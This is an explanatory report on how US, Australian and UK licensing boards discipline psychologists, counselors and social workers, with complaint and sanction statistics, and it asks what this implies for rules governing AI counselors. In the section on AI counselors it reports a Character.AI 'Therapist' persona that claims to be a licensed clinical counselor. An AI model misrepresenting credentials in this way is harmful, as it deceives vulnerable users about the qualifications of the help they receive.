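# What therapists are disciplined for, and what it implies for norms governing AI counselors

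## Licences, ethics codes and model specifications

In the United States, a person who offers psychotherapy to the public normally needs a state licence. The licensing board that grants it can also restrict it or take it away. Most therapists also work under an ethics code, the written rules of a professional association. In the last few years, large numbers of people have begun turning to language models such as ChatGPT for help with the problems people take to therapists. No board licenses these models as therapists, but the companies that build them write documents about how they should behave. These documents address some of the same subjects as the therapists' codes, such as honesty, avoiding harm, and what to do when someone talks of suicide. To compare the two, it helps to know how the therapists' codes work, and in particular which rules a therapist can be disciplined for breaking.

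### Who counts as a therapist

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues note in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* that "therapist" can apply to social workers, counselors, psychiatrists and psychologists. Psychiatrists are physicians who prescribe medicine and answer to medical boards. Most other therapists belong to one of four licensed professions.

Psychologists, who usually hold a doctorate, test, assess and treat people for mental health conditions. According to the Kids Mental Health Foundation (2024), clinical social workers have master's degrees and draw on knowledge of families, communities and other social systems. They can also diagnose and treat mental health conditions. Professional counselors' titles and required training vary by state, but most have at least a master's degree and clinical experience, according to the Mayo Clinic's *What type of mental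 health provider do you need?* Marriage and family therapists train in both individual and family therapy. These four professions generally do not prescribe medicine.

A licence permits its holder to do the work and use the title. Under the California Legislature's *CA Bus & Prof Code Section 2903*, nobody may practise psychology, or claim to be a psychologist, without one. The section defines practice broadly, as any service that applies psychological principles to understanding, predicting or influencing behaviour, and lists counseling, psychotherapy and hypnosis among the methods. Read literally, that would cover much of the helping professions, so the legislature wrote exceptions. Section 2908, in the *2020 California Code*, allows physicians, clinical social workers, nurses, optometrists and attorneys, among others, to continue their own overlapping work. *Business and Professions Code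 section 2910* allows schools, universities and government agencies to employ psychologists who have no licence, provided those employees offer nothing to people outside the organisation. Anyone who does the work or uses the title without a licence or an exception is engaged in unlicensed practice.

A state can have several licensing boards. In California, the Board of Psychology handles psychologists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses clinical social workers, professional clinical counselors, marriage and family therapists and educational psychologists, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2025). A figure from a single board therefore rarely covers all therapists.

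### Who can act on misconduct

If a psychologist who works at a clinic begins a sexual relationship with a client, five kinds of body could act, and each controls something different.

A licensing board has jurisdiction only over the licence to practise, as the LPCA, an association of professional counselors in Georgia, tells people considering a complaint. It does not compensate the client, and it can discipline a therapist only if it finds a violation of the laws and rules governing practice; bad therapy alone is not enough. Still, the board's power is the one therapists have most reason to fear, because a psychologist without a licence cannot lawfully see private clients in that state.

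A professional association controls membership. Under its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), the American Psychological Association (APA) can expel a member for breaking its standards and notify other bodies of the expulsion. But psychologists do not need to belong to the APA to practise, so an expelled member with a valid licence can carry on. The APA has also given up much of this enforcement work. Pope (2018), in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints*, quotes its announcement that it would accept complaints "only if there is no alternative forum to hear the complaint", on the ground that it lacks a government's powers of investigation. For a licensed psychologist, the licensing board is nearly always available as that alternative. Pope, a psychologist, objects that the APA can now adopt ethical rules without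 taking responsibility for holding its members to them. By contrast, the *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT) names the association's own ethics committee as the enforcer.

To win damages for malpractice in civil court, a client has to show, roughly, that the therapist's care fell below a competent level and that this caused harm. Proof that the therapist broke an ethics code is not enough by itself, and the APA did not intend its code as a basis for civil liability. Losing a lawsuit does not remove the therapist's licence, although the licensing board may open its own case.

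Insurers and employers control the therapist's income. A health plan can drop a therapist from the list of providers it pays for, and a malpractice insurer can refuse cover. The APA's code lists "payors for health services" among the bodies that may impose sanctions for a breach. An employer can dismiss a therapist but need not apply the profession's rules when deciding. Pope worries that a complaint about a company's psychologist may go to the personnel department, and one about a military psychologist to the chain of command, and that either may view conflicts of interest or deception quite differently from the APA.

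The APA may act against a member solely because a board has suspended or revoked the member's licence, or because a court has convicted the member of a felony. A therapist who loses a licence may therefore lose APA membership as well.

### How an ethics code is built

The APA's code has two main parts, which differ greatly in how they can be enforced. The first sets out five General Principles: beneficence and nonmaleficence (doing good and avoiding harm), fidelity and responsibility, integrity, justice, and respect for people's rights and dignity. Under the principle of beneficence, psychologists "strive to benefit those with whom they work". The APA describes the principles as aspirations that "should not form the basis for imposing sanctions", so a psychologist cannot lose a licence for failing to strive to benefit clients.

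The Ethical Standards follow the principles, in ten numbered sections that run from resolving ethical disputes to the conduct of therapy. They are enforceable, meaning that a breach can be punished. Standard 10.05 is a single sentence: psychologists "do not engage in sexual intimacies with current therapy clients/patients". Ignorance of a standard is no defence. The standards apply to professional activities, not to private life, and an act that no standard mentions may still be unethical.

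Standard 10.05 is a bright-line rule, which means that establishing a breach requires only a plain fact and no judgment about the quality of the care. Here the fact is whether the therapist had sex with a current client.

Much of the code is softer than this. Avoiding harm appears in both halves, once as an ideal and once as Standard 3.04, which obliges psychologists to take "reasonable steps" to avoid harming clients. The APA defines "reasonable" as what psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances would generally judge right, given what the psychologist in question knew or should have known. It says such words leave room for professional judgement, prevent unfair results, let one rule fit many kinds of work, and keep the rules from going out of date. They also make a breach harder to prove, because someone has to establish what other psychologists would have done.

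The APA's definition comes close to the legal idea of a standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done in the same situation. If a client mentions suicide and the therapist changes the subject, the standard is what a competent therapist would have asked instead.

A dual relationship is a social, financial or sexual relationship that a therapist has with a client in addition to the therapeutic one. For example, a therapist might hire a client to do the clinic's accounts. The APA calls this a "multiple relationship", and its Standard 3.05 requires psychologists to avoid one if it could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or if it risks exploiting or harming the client. Other multiple relationships are not unethical, so a therapist in a small town who buys bread from a client's bakery has probably done nothing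 wrong. Sexual relationships with clients fall under their own stricter rules, and data sets on discipline often count them separately.

Standard 10.08, on former clients, contains both sorts of rule. Sex with a former client within two years of the end of therapy breaches the code, and the dates alone settle whether that limit applies. After two years, the rule requires judgement. The psychologist may have such a relationship only in "the most unusual circumstances" and must demonstrate that there was no exploitation. The standard lists seven relevant factors, including how intense the therapy was, the former client's mental state, and whether the therapist hinted during treatment at a later romance.

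Counselors and social workers have their own codes, which Iftikhar and colleagues describe as largely similar to the APA's. The associations revise these codes. The APA's 2024 draft revision, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*, has eight principles instead of five, and neither set is backed by sanctions. *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, still lists the revision as a draft.

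### How a private code becomes law

The APA cannot revoke a licence, and its code can affect one only when a state adopts it. California adopted the code by reference in *Business and Professions Code section 2936*, under which the Board of Psychology treats it as the accepted standard of care when evaluating disciplinary cases. *Business and Professions Code section 2954.6* does the same for psychoanalysts with the code of the American Psychoanalytic Association. The board prints the APA's code alongside the statutes in its *Laws and Regulations* book. Georgia copied the standards into its own regulations, and the version reproduced by the legal publisher Justia keeps the APA's numbering.

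A board that has adopted the APA's code can punish any psychologist it licenses for violating it, including one who never joined the APA. The APA states in its 2024 draft that it does not control how boards use or interpret the code.

Pope points out, however, that many state boards have not made the APA's current code part of their licensing law, and that many states may have no equivalent of the two-year rule on former clients. An act that ends a therapist's career in one state could therefore break no enforceable rule in another.

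### What a board can impose

The California Board of Psychology's *Spectrum of Administrative Actions* (2018) sets out the possible outcomes of a complaint, from no action to loss of the licence. Other states use different names for some of the steps.

| Outcome | What it means for the psychologist | Public? | Formal discipline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case closed | No action | No | No |
| Educational letter | A warning about a minor infraction that harmed nobody, such as an advertisement without a licence number | No | No |
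| Citation and fine | $100 to $2,500 per violation, with an order to stop | Yes | No |
| Letter of reproval | A written reprimand for a relatively minor violation, sometimes with compulsory coursework | Yes | Yes |
| Probation | Practice continues under conditions, with revocation held in reserve | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension | A period without practising, as part of a probation order | Yes | Yes |
| Interim suspension order | An immediate halt to practice, where the public faces an immediate threat | Yes | Yes |
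| Surrender | The psychologist gives up the licence instead of going through a hearing | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation | The board takes the licence away | Yes | Yes |

The letter of reproval is the lowest level of formal discipline, meaning a public sanction on the licence. A citation is also public, but California does not class it as discipline, so a count of disciplined psychologists leaves out people the board has fined. An educational letter is not public.

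Probation and surrender can both sound milder than they are. To impose probation, the board revokes the licence and then suspends the revocation, so a psychologist who breaks the conditions can lose the licence. A psychologist who surrenders a licence may admit nothing at the time, but must agree that the allegations will count as true in any later petition to get it back. After a surrender or a revocation, the psychologist must wait three years to petition.

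When it is too late for a criminal prosecution, the board can fine people who practised without ever having had a licence. If they do not pay, it can have their telephones disconnected.

### AI counselors and their written rules

An AI counselor is a language model used for mental health support, whether or not the developer built or sold it for that purpose. An app advertised as therapy is one, and so is a general chatbot while it answers a question about panic attacks. Iftikhar and colleagues use a narrower term, "LLM counselor", for a large language model (LLM) that someone has prompted to act as a therapist. They avoid calling it a "therapist" because they argue that it should not have that role. On Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, they found a persona named Therapist that was described as a licensed clinical professional counselor, with a small disclaimer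 at the bottom of the page that users should treat everything it said as fiction. A person who made the same claim to clients without holding a licence would risk a case for unlicensed practice.

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers also use these documents in training their models, which no association can do with its members. Like the APA's code, they combine broad ideals with flat prohibitions. An enforceable standard in the APA's code, however, differs from an ideal because an outside body can penalise a psychologist for breaking the standard. A language model has no licence, membership or salary to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, and a court or regulator may be able to take action against the developer, but the loss then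 falls on the company rather than on the model that gave the advice.

How much outside enforcement matters depends on why therapists follow their codes. If they do so mainly because a board could end their careers, a model specification with no outside enforcer is a weak safeguard. But codes may work mostly through training and habit, in which case a model trained on its own rules could conceivably follow them better than therapists follow theirs.

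## How a complaint becomes a sanction, and why most do not

Complaints to the California Board of Psychology seldom lead to formal discipline. The board's *Sunset Review Report 2025* (2025), written for the legislators who review its work, reports 1,275 complaints and 19 formal disciplinary actions in the fiscal year from July 2023 to June 2024, or about three actions for every 200 complaints.

### From the complaint to the expert's opinion

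Suppose a client complains that a psychologist kept changing the subject whenever the client mentioned suicide. Staff at the psychology board first check whether the board has authority over that person. If the person is actually a marriage and family therapist or a psychiatrist, the case belongs to another board. *Agenda Item 12 Enforcement Committee Report*, by Phillips (2026), who manages the board's enforcement programme, gives this as a reason for closing cases at intake. In 2023/24 intake took about a week, and the board closed 355 complaints at that stage and referred 912, or 72%, for investigation.

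Some cases start without a complaint from a client. Malpractice insurers must report settlements above $3,000 to the board, courts must report judgments above $30,000, and prosecutors must report felony charges against a psychologist. Health plans must report when they end or restrict a psychologist's privileges for disciplinary reasons.

The board then ranks the case by urgency. Sexual misconduct, gross negligence and other acts that seriously harm clients rank highest, with unlicensed practice just below. Both kinds of case go to the Division of Investigation, a state unit outside the board. The board's own staff handle cases it considers routine, such as poor record-keeping, false advertising or a psychologist abandoning a patient.

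Most investigations are desk investigations, in which an analyst asks for records and explanations in writing or by telephone to establish what happened. The board opened 1,014 of these in 2023/24, compared with 57 conducted by sworn investigators.

In the suicide example, the analyst cannot settle the matter from the records alone, so the board asks another psychologist for an opinion on the standard of care. The board has only 52 of these experts. They need at least three years' experience in the relevant field and a clean disciplinary record, and they are hard to recruit, partly because psychologists can earn more elsewhere. Specialists in child custody, brain injury and court work are particularly scarce.

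If the expert finds what the board calls a "simple departure" from the standard of care, the board issues a citation, usually with a fine. The average fine is $1,500, and the maximum is now $5,000, up from $2,500 in the board's 2018 guide. A citation is not formal discipline, so a case can be missing from the disciplinary figures even when the board agrees with the client that the psychologist's care was substandard.

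### From the accusation to the sanction

For anything more serious, the board refers the case to the state attorney general, whose lawyers prosecute it. According to Phillips, the file must by then include a desk investigation, an initial and a final expert review, and a report from the Division of Investigation.

In California, a deputy attorney general decides whether the evidence is strong enough for an accusation, which is a formal statement of charges. The deputy can draft the accusation, ask for more investigation, or reject the case. The *Attorney General’s Annual Report on Accusations Prosecuted for Department of Consumer Affairs* (2026) lists 29 referrals from the state's psychology board in 2024/25. That year the office rejected four of the board's cases and asked for further investigation in eight, and the board filed 19 accusations.

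The two offices disagree about how much proof these cases need. Phillips says the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. The California Attorney General says it is clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, for any licence that requires specific education and examinations, as a psychologist's does. The Attorney General is probably right, since that office's lawyers have to prove these cases. Under the higher standard, a board could think a client's story is more likely true than false and still be unable to discipline the psychologist.

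After receiving the accusation, the psychologist has 15 days to reply. A psychologist who does not reply or misses the hearing loses by default. Most settle, for example by agreeing to probation or to give up their licence. If there is no settlement, an administrative law judge hears the case and proposes a decision, which the board can adopt, soften, toughen or reject. The psychologist can then ask a court to review the result.

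The board calculates that it settled 76% of its cases over the three years to June 2024, with 59 settlements and 19 hearings. The 19 hearings include five defaults, so a judge proposed a decision in only 14 of the 78 cases, or 18%. Most of the public record of misconduct is therefore what a psychologist and the board's lawyers agreed to write down, which may leave out some of what happened.

### Three years of California figures

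The board's table of enforcement statistics covers three fiscal years. The percentages in the last row are calculated from its figures.

| | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 1,127 | 1,136 | 1,275 |
| Referred for investigation | 779 | 808 | 912 |
| Citations | 33 | 17 | 29 |
| Cases sent to the attorney general | 52 | 42 | 30 |
| Accusations filed | 29 | 20 | 12 |
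| Disciplinary outcomes | 36 | 25 | 19 |
| Average days from complaint to discipline | 1,176 | 1,160 | 973 |
| Disciplinary outcomes as a share of complaints | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.5% |

For every 1,000 complaints in 2023/24, the board issued 23 citations, sent 24 cases to the attorney general, and filed 9 accusations. The most common reason for a citation is that a psychologist has not completed required continuing education, so some citations had nothing to do with a client.

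These rates are rough because the complaints and outcomes in any one column mostly belong to different cases. In 2023/24, the board took an average of 973 days (two years and eight months) from complaint to discipline, so a typical case began in 2021. This delay also explains how the board could impose discipline 19 times in a year when it filed only 12 accusations. Pooling the three years reduces the mismatch and gives 80 disciplinary outcomes for 3,538 complaints, or 2.3%.

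The board's commentary implies a different rate from its table. In the commentary, the board reports 1,157 complaints for 2023/24 and 86 cases closed with disciplinary action, which would make 7.4%, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The table is easier to believe because the board's two breakdowns of outcomes both add up to 19. One consists of two revocations, five surrenders, ten probations and two public reprimands, and the other of 13 settlements, five judges' decisions and one default. The attorney general's office, which keeps its own records, completed a similar number of the board's cases the following year, 21.

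The table also shows that an average investigation took 200 days in 2023/24, but the cases the board referred for prosecution took 843. The board's target for the whole process, from complaint to discipline, is 540 days. The board attributes the delay to things it cannot control, including formal investigations that take a year or longer and a wait of about 12 months for a hearing.

### Why so few complaints succeed

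Two to five analysts handled more than 10,804 complaints between 2016 and 2026, according to Phillips. Each has 120 to 160 open complaints at a time, and occasionally 200. An analyst with 140 open complaints who works 40 hours a week can spend about 17 minutes a week on each. The workload could grow if the legislature passes a bill on AI in therapy that a state senator introduced in January 2026.

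About 40% of complainants do not cooperate with the investigation. Phillips does not explain why, but a case could fail without them. In the suicide example, only the client and the psychologist were in the room, so if the client stops answering letters, the board is left with the psychologist's account and notes.

Anonymous complaints are even less likely to lead to enforcement. Phillips counts 501 of them, of which 0.6%, or about three, led to enforcement. That count is doubtful, since the board's own table lists 712 in just three years. Of 402 complaints involving social media, 3.2% led to enforcement, and in about 40% the board ran into limits on its jurisdiction.

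Who complains seems to matter everywhere. *Fitness to practise referrals and outcomes data*, quarterly figures on social workers in England, shows that the regulator closed 97% of concerns from members of the public at the first stage, compared with 56% of those from sources it groups as "other". Members of the public may complain about things that are not misconduct, or they may be worse at presenting evidence, but we can't tell which from these figures.

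The California board must file an accusation within three years of discovering the alleged misconduct or seven years of the act, whichever comes first. Sexual misconduct has a ten-year limit, and the law allows extra time in some other cases, such as those involving minors. Phillips counts 131 cases over about ten years that ran past the limit, or 1.1% of complaints, so expired deadlines explain very few of the board's closures. Deadlines still endanger the most serious cases. If the three-year period starts when the complaint arrives, an 843-day investigation takes up more than three-quarters of it.

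Phillips reports that formal discipline fell by 98.7% between 2019 and 2024. That cannot be true of the number of psychologists disciplined. A 98.7% fall to 19 outcomes would mean the board had about 1,460 in 2019, more than all the complaints it receives in a year. Phillips's summary also gives a 2024 discipline rate of 70%, explained as "170 of 243 by AG", but the board sent the attorney general's office only 29 cases in 2024/25. Some of these totals seem to count violations, and one case can contain several. The sunset report shows a smaller fall, from 36 outcomes to 19 in two years, or 47%. Accusations, which had fallen to 12, rose to 19 the year after.

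### Custody disputes

Psychologists who evaluate parents for family courts attract complaints because their recommendation about where a child should live usually disappoints one parent, who can continue the dispute by complaining to the board. In a survey of 117 psychologists who did custody work, 63% had faced a board complaint. Few of the complaints they described led to discipline.

In California, custody complaints are hard to prove because of what Phillips calls a "dual-consent barrier", which seems to mean that the board needs both parents' consent to obtain the records. At a 2018 meeting, the board identified legal obstacles to obtaining documents, but it says it has not found a legislator willing to sponsor a change. Custody cases make up only 2.1% of the board's complaints, too few to explain the low overall rate of discipline. They peaked at 38 in 2022 and dropped to eight in 2024.

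### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia registers psychologists nationally and publishes outcomes for them separately from other professions. The Psychology Board of Australia's *2024/25 annual summary* covers 802 closed complaints, which Australia calls notifications. Of these, 68.7% ended with no further action, including cases where the psychologist had already put things right. Another 18.5% went to, or stayed with, a different body. The remaining 12.9% ended in some action against the psychologist.

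| Outcome | California, share of complaints, 2021/22 to 2023/24 | Australia, share of closed notifications, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence suspended, surrendered or lost | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Practice continues under conditions | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Caution or reprimand | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Other | 0.1% | none listed |
| All outcomes | 2.3% | 12.9% |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable because the Australian figures include undertakings, which are promises a psychologist makes to the regulator and may be much lighter than Californian probation. This probably explains part of the gap, because the gap is widest for conditions, at nearly ten to one, compared with two and a half to one for suspension or loss of a licence. Australian regulators seem readier to impose modest measures in cases where California would fine the psychologist or do nothing.

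Australia also appears to be keeping up with its workload. Haggan (2026), in *Ahpra celebrates ‘early answers’ over notifications*, reports that Ahpra, the agency that runs the national scheme, received 12,698 notifications about all health professions in 2025/26 and completed 13,171.

In the United Kingdom, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) regulates psychologists and 14 other professions. Its *Fitness To Practise Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records 2,409 concerns, 397 of them about psychologists. The HCPC first checks whether it can deal with a concern, then investigates and decides whether the matter is serious enough to continue. A panel next considers whether there is a realistic prospect of proving the allegation, and a tribunal hears the remaining cases. The report combines outcomes for all 15 professions. In 2024/25 the tribunal imposed 146 sanctions, or six for every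 100 new concerns.

That ratio has the same weakness as the Californian one. The HCPC's *Fitness to Practise Data ‘Decisions taken this year’ Supplementary Report 2 2024-25* (2026) gives the share of cases that passed each stage. After the first check, 51.6% of cases met the threshold for seriousness, panels found a case to answer in 48.5% of those they considered, and tribunals imposed a sanction in 61.8% of theirs. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that about 15 of every 100 concerns that pass the first check would eventually end in a sanction. Dividing the year's sanctions by the number of concerns that passed that check gives only seven per 100. The HCPC warns that many of the year's decisions relate to older concerns, so neither figure follows a single group of cases. The HCPC's *Fitness to practise data tracking concerns through to decision supplementary report 3* does, tracing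 what happened to the concerns that passed the first check in 2023/24. A similar report from California would show what happened to its complaints, which its annual table does not.

The British system is also slow. The Professional Standards Authority's *Monitoring Report* (2025) found that the HCPC had again failed to meet its standard for timeliness, and the authority took its concerns to the minister responsible for health.

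### Are boards too lenient or too harsh?

The low rate of discipline is only part of the case that boards are too lenient. California took nearly three years on average to discipline a psychologist, yet in the three years to June 2024 it obtained just one interim order stopping or restricting someone's practice in the meantime. So most psychologists the board eventually disciplined could keep seeing clients while it investigated. The board also did not order anyone to repay a client or an insurer in the four years to June 2024.

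A low sanction rate does not prove that the board is too lenient, however. Complaints are unproven, and many concern a fee, a decision that somebody disliked, or a profession the board does not regulate. The board would be too lenient if it were closing cases in which a psychologist had seriously harmed a client. To find out whether it is, an independent reviewer would have to reread a sample of the closed files.

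Some psychologists complain instead that licensing boards are too harsh. Peterson (2001), in *Recognizing Concerns About How Some Licensing Boards Are Treating Psychologists*, argued that some boards' practices put psychologists at greater risk of losing their livelihood, savings and health. An accused psychologist may have to pay for a defence even if the board drops the case. In the custody survey, a third of those who had faced complaints had no liability insurance to cover the complaints. The same psychologists described the process as stressful but had a very favourable view of licensing boards.

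For *Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions of a state psychology licensing board* (2023), researchers at the University of Ottawa tried to measure how harsh Kentucky's board was. They collected 65 disciplinary records from 2000 to 2020, about three a year. Two researchers rated each case from 0 to 5 for harm or risk to clients, with paperwork failures at the bottom and abuse at the top. The team then compared the ratings with the penalties. If the board had been punishing in proportion to harm, cases with higher ratings should have received harsher penalties.

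The heaviest penalties were linked to how much harm the psychologist had done, although the link was only small to moderate. Psychologists in more harmful cases received longer probation and suspension, and lost their licences more often. But the researchers found no relationship between harm and the size of fines or the hours of compulsory education or supervision. A psychologist with untidy records could apparently be fined as much as one who had hurt a client. The researchers call this a two-tiered system and suggest that it leaves room for bias.

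They also interviewed five psychologists, two of whom later withdrew because they feared retaliation. One of the others, whom the researchers call Andrea, had applied for a temporary licence and heard nothing for five months, despite repeated emails and calls. The board then investigated Andrea for unlicensed practice. Its investigator found Andrea not at fault, but the board issued a private admonishment and refused to count a year of supervised work.

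The study has serious weaknesses. The researchers rated the harm themselves, and some contributors had practised in Kentucky and already shared the concern that the board was too harsh. The board might also reasonably base a fine on something other than harm to clients, such as dishonesty. The researchers argue that the board treated early-career psychologists more severely, but only one of their comparisons, on hours of compulsory education, was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.048). With several comparisons, one such result can easily occur by chance.

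The researchers also looked only at cases that ended in discipline. They could show that the board's lesser penalties were inconsistent, but not how many complaints it had dismissed or how harmful the conduct alleged in them was. A board could fine one psychologist too heavily for bad paperwork and also dismiss a complaint from a client whom another psychologist had badly hurt.

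## The reasons boards give when they discipline

When a licensing board disciplines a therapist, it records one or more reasons. Associations of boards and a few researchers have counted these reasons for psychologists, counselors and social workers. The counts differ a lot, partly because the professions differ and partly because the counts use different categories.

### Psychologists

The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) collects disciplinary actions from the boards that license psychologists. Its *Historical Discipline Report* (ASPPB, 2026) covers 7,730 actions between 1974 and 2025. Boards cited unprofessional conduct in 1,159 of them (15.0%), sexual misconduct in 1,069 (13.8%) and negligence in 879 (11.4%). The next most common reasons were non-sexual dual relationships (721, or 9.3%), criminal convictions (613, or 7.9%), inadequate records (498, or 6.4%)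 and continuing education, the courses a therapist must take to keep a licence (472, or 6.1%).

Single years can differ considerably from the total. In 2023 negligence came first with 19 cases, just ahead of non-sexual dual relationships with 17. In 2024 continuing education came first with 34 cases, though it had not been in the top ten the year before. In 2025 it fell to six cases, and negligence (21) and sexual misconduct (20) led. A single state checking its psychologists' course certificates could produce a spike like the one in 2024, but the ASPPB does not break the reasons down by state.

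Boards reported only 138 to 185 actions a year from 2021 to 2025, so it is safer to pool the five years. Negligence ranked first or second each year and appears in 118 of the 812 actions, or 14.5%. Sexual misconduct appears in between 50 and 56, or about 6 or 7%, which is half its share since 1974. The exact number is unknown because sexual misconduct missed the top ten in 2024. The counts don't show whether psychologists are having sex with clients less often than they did in the 1980s, clients are reporting it less, or boards are filing it under another label.

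### Counselors

Boards discipline counselors much more often over administrative requirements than for breaching confidentiality or working beyond their competence. *Licensure Board Actions Against Professional Counselors* (Ahia and Boccone, 2017) sorted the violations in 28 states' online disciplinary records from 2009 to 2013 into 30 kinds. Continuing education violations were the most common, with 263, compared with 145 for dual relationships. Another 71 violations involved counseling without the proper licence. Breaches of confidentiality and negligence came up 22 times each. Working beyond one's competence came up seven times, half as often as defaulting on a student loan.

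Ahia and Boccone report 999 violations, 263 of them involving continuing education. That is 26.3%, but they give the share as 31.5%. Their percentages imply a total of about 834, which is probably the number of cases, since one case can contain several violations. Tennessee alone supplied 95 of the 263. Ahia and Boccone calculate that the share would drop to 18.6% without Tennessee, but this figure is a share of violations. If each of the 95 was a separate case, the share of cases would drop to about 22.7%. Continuing education is still the most common violation without Tennessee, with 168 violations.

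Wilkinson, Smith and Wimberly (2019), in *Trends in Ethical Complaints Leading to Professional Counseling Licensing Boards Disciplinary Actions*, analysed 936 actions from 2010 to 2014. They also found that the most frequent violations included those involving continuing education, dual relationships and misrepresented credentials. The two studies share four years and must have counted many of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

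An older survey, published by Neukrug, Milliken and Walden in 2001, collected reports from boards in 30 states on complaints against counselors. According to Ahia and Boccone, 24% of the complaints were about dual relationships, 17% about incompetence, 7% about sexual relationships with clients and 5% about breaches of confidentiality. Incompetence was a common complaint, but in the later study boards disciplined counselors for exceeding their competence in under 1% of cases and for negligence in 2.6%.

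One explanation is that clients complain about incompetence, which is hard to prove, whereas a board can find a missing course certificate without a complaint. The two surveys used different categories and covered different states, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this. Insurance data show a similar pattern, though. CNA and HPSO's *Counselor Professional Liability Exposure Claim Report* (2024) covers board complaints from 2018 to 2023 in which the insurer paid for a counselor's defence. Sexual misconduct was the main allegation in 14.3% of them, failure to maintain professional standards in 11.7%, breach of confidentiality in 8.6% and practising beyond one's competence in 6.8%. Continuing education is not among the top ten allegations, perhaps because few counselors hire a lawyer over a missed course.

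### Social workers

*Sanctioned Social Workers* (Boland-Prom, 2011) is the largest study to collect social workers' cases directly from state boards. It covers 2,607 people whom boards in 49 states and the District of Columbia sanctioned between 2000 and 2009. The most common reason was a problem with the licence itself, such as missed continuing education or a lapsed licence. Dual relationships came second, followed by problems with basic practice (records, confidentiality and informed consent) and then crime.

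Boland-Prom warns that few states match this national ranking. Licence problems made up more than 30% of cases in only five states, including California and Tennessee. Dual relationships passed 30% in 14 states, including Texas and Oregon, and crime did so in New York and Maryland. A social worker's chance of being disciplined for a particular breach seems to depend heavily on what the local board looks for and what its statute covers.

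*Dismantling Structures That Impede Clinical Social Work Practice* (Cooper-Bolinskey, 2022) gives a more recent count from the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal government's register of actions against health workers. The register had 12,621 entries on clinical social workers between 1990 and 2019. Continuing education was again the most common reason, at 10.9%, followed by practising without a valid licence at 9.6%. Sexual misconduct made up 3.4%. The register also includes malpractice payments, so not all the entries are board cases.

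There is at least one exception to the pattern. Magiste's *Prevalence rates of substantiated and adjudicated ethics violations* (2019) examined 592 cases from one state's licensing agency over 28 years and found that poor care was among the common violations, along with problems with continuing education and boundaries.

The table puts the three professions side by side.

| Reason | Psychologists, 1974–2025 (share of actions) | Counselors, 2009–2013 (share of about 834 cases) | Clinical social workers, 1990–2019 (share of entries) |
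|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing education | 6.1% | 31.5% | 10.9% |
| No valid licence | outside top ten | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| Sexual misconduct | 13.8% | no separate category | 3.4% |
| Dual relationships | 9.3% (non-sexual) | 17.4% | not given |
| Unprofessional conduct | 15.0% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| Negligence | 11.4% | 2.6% | not given |
| Crime | 7.9% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Inadequate records | 6.4% | 5.2% | not given |

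Boards cited negligence against psychologists over four times as often as against counselors. Psychologists do more testing and court work, where mistakes end up in written reports, and this may explain part of the difference. Psychology boards may also prefer the term "negligence."

### Problems with the counts

Most cases involve more than one reason. The ASPPB data list 12,130 reasons for 7,730 actions, so the shares above cannot be added together. Some people are also subject to more than one action. The Association of Social Work Boards' *Public Protection Database* holds 12,001 actions against 8,417 social workers.

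Some labels reveal little about what a therapist did. "Unprofessional conduct", the most common reason for disciplining psychologists, could mean shouting at a client or lying to an insurer. Almost half of the reasons in the ASPPB's database (5,627) belong to 76 smaller categories that its report does not break down. Boland-Prom makes the same complaint about the National Practitioner Data Bank, whose broad terms cover most social workers' cases without describing what they did.

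Even a specific label can cover acts that differ greatly in seriousness. Ahia and Boccone describe an Idaho counselor who used Facebook to offer free help to women who had experienced sexual assault or described themselves as sex addicts. About 20 replied, and the online sessions became sexually explicit. Ahia and Boccone classed this as a dual relationship. They put a number of Texas cases in the same category because the Texas board had published only the words "dual relationships" about them.

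Splitting a category can also change which reason ranks first. The ASPPB has separate labels for negligence, substandard care, substandard skill and substandard testing, which had 22, 8, 6 and 6 cases in 2024. They total 42, more than the 34 for continuing education, officially that year's leading reason. Some psychologists may be counted twice in the 42, so the report doesn't show which was more common.

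Some cases end in a settlement in which the psychologist neither admits nor denies the charges. Boards used the ASPPB's label for these agreements nine times in 2021 and seven times in 2024. The recorded reason in these cases is an allegation that no judge assessed.

Finally, the databases contain only the actions that boards report. US boards must report their actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, but Boland-Prom still found hundreds more sanctioned social workers than the Data Bank listed for the same years. Most counts also leave out private warnings.

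California's psychology board has published its own table of violations, which adds another difficulty. Phillips lists 175 instances of gross negligence, 165 of repeated negligent acts, 151 of unlicensed practice and 127 of fraud or dishonesty. A column headed "Disc.%" gives 80.6% for gross negligence and 10.6% for unlicensed practice. These percentages cannot be the share of cases in which each violation appeared, as a note defines them, because the first implies a total of about 217 cases and the second about 1,425.

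The column makes more sense as the share of cases of each type of violation that ended in discipline. Unlicensed practice would then have a low percentage because many of the people involved have no licence for the board to discipline. This is a guess, and the percentages are not safe to use until the board explains them.

### Which breaches cost a licence

A common reason for discipline is not necessarily a serious one. For the 2,607 social workers in Boland-Prom's study, the most severe penalty was loss of the licence in 22% of cases (302 revocations and 272 surrenders), suspension in 18%, a warning in 17% and a fine in 14%. Among counselors, Ahia and Boccone found fines in 54% of cases and compulsory courses in 45%. Neither study reports which penalties were given for which breaches.

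The ASPPB does not link them either, though its yearly totals hint at a connection. In 2024, when missed courses were the leading reason, four of the 185 actions boards took against psychologists were licence revocations. In 2025, when negligence and sexual misconduct were the leading reasons, 12 of 158 were.

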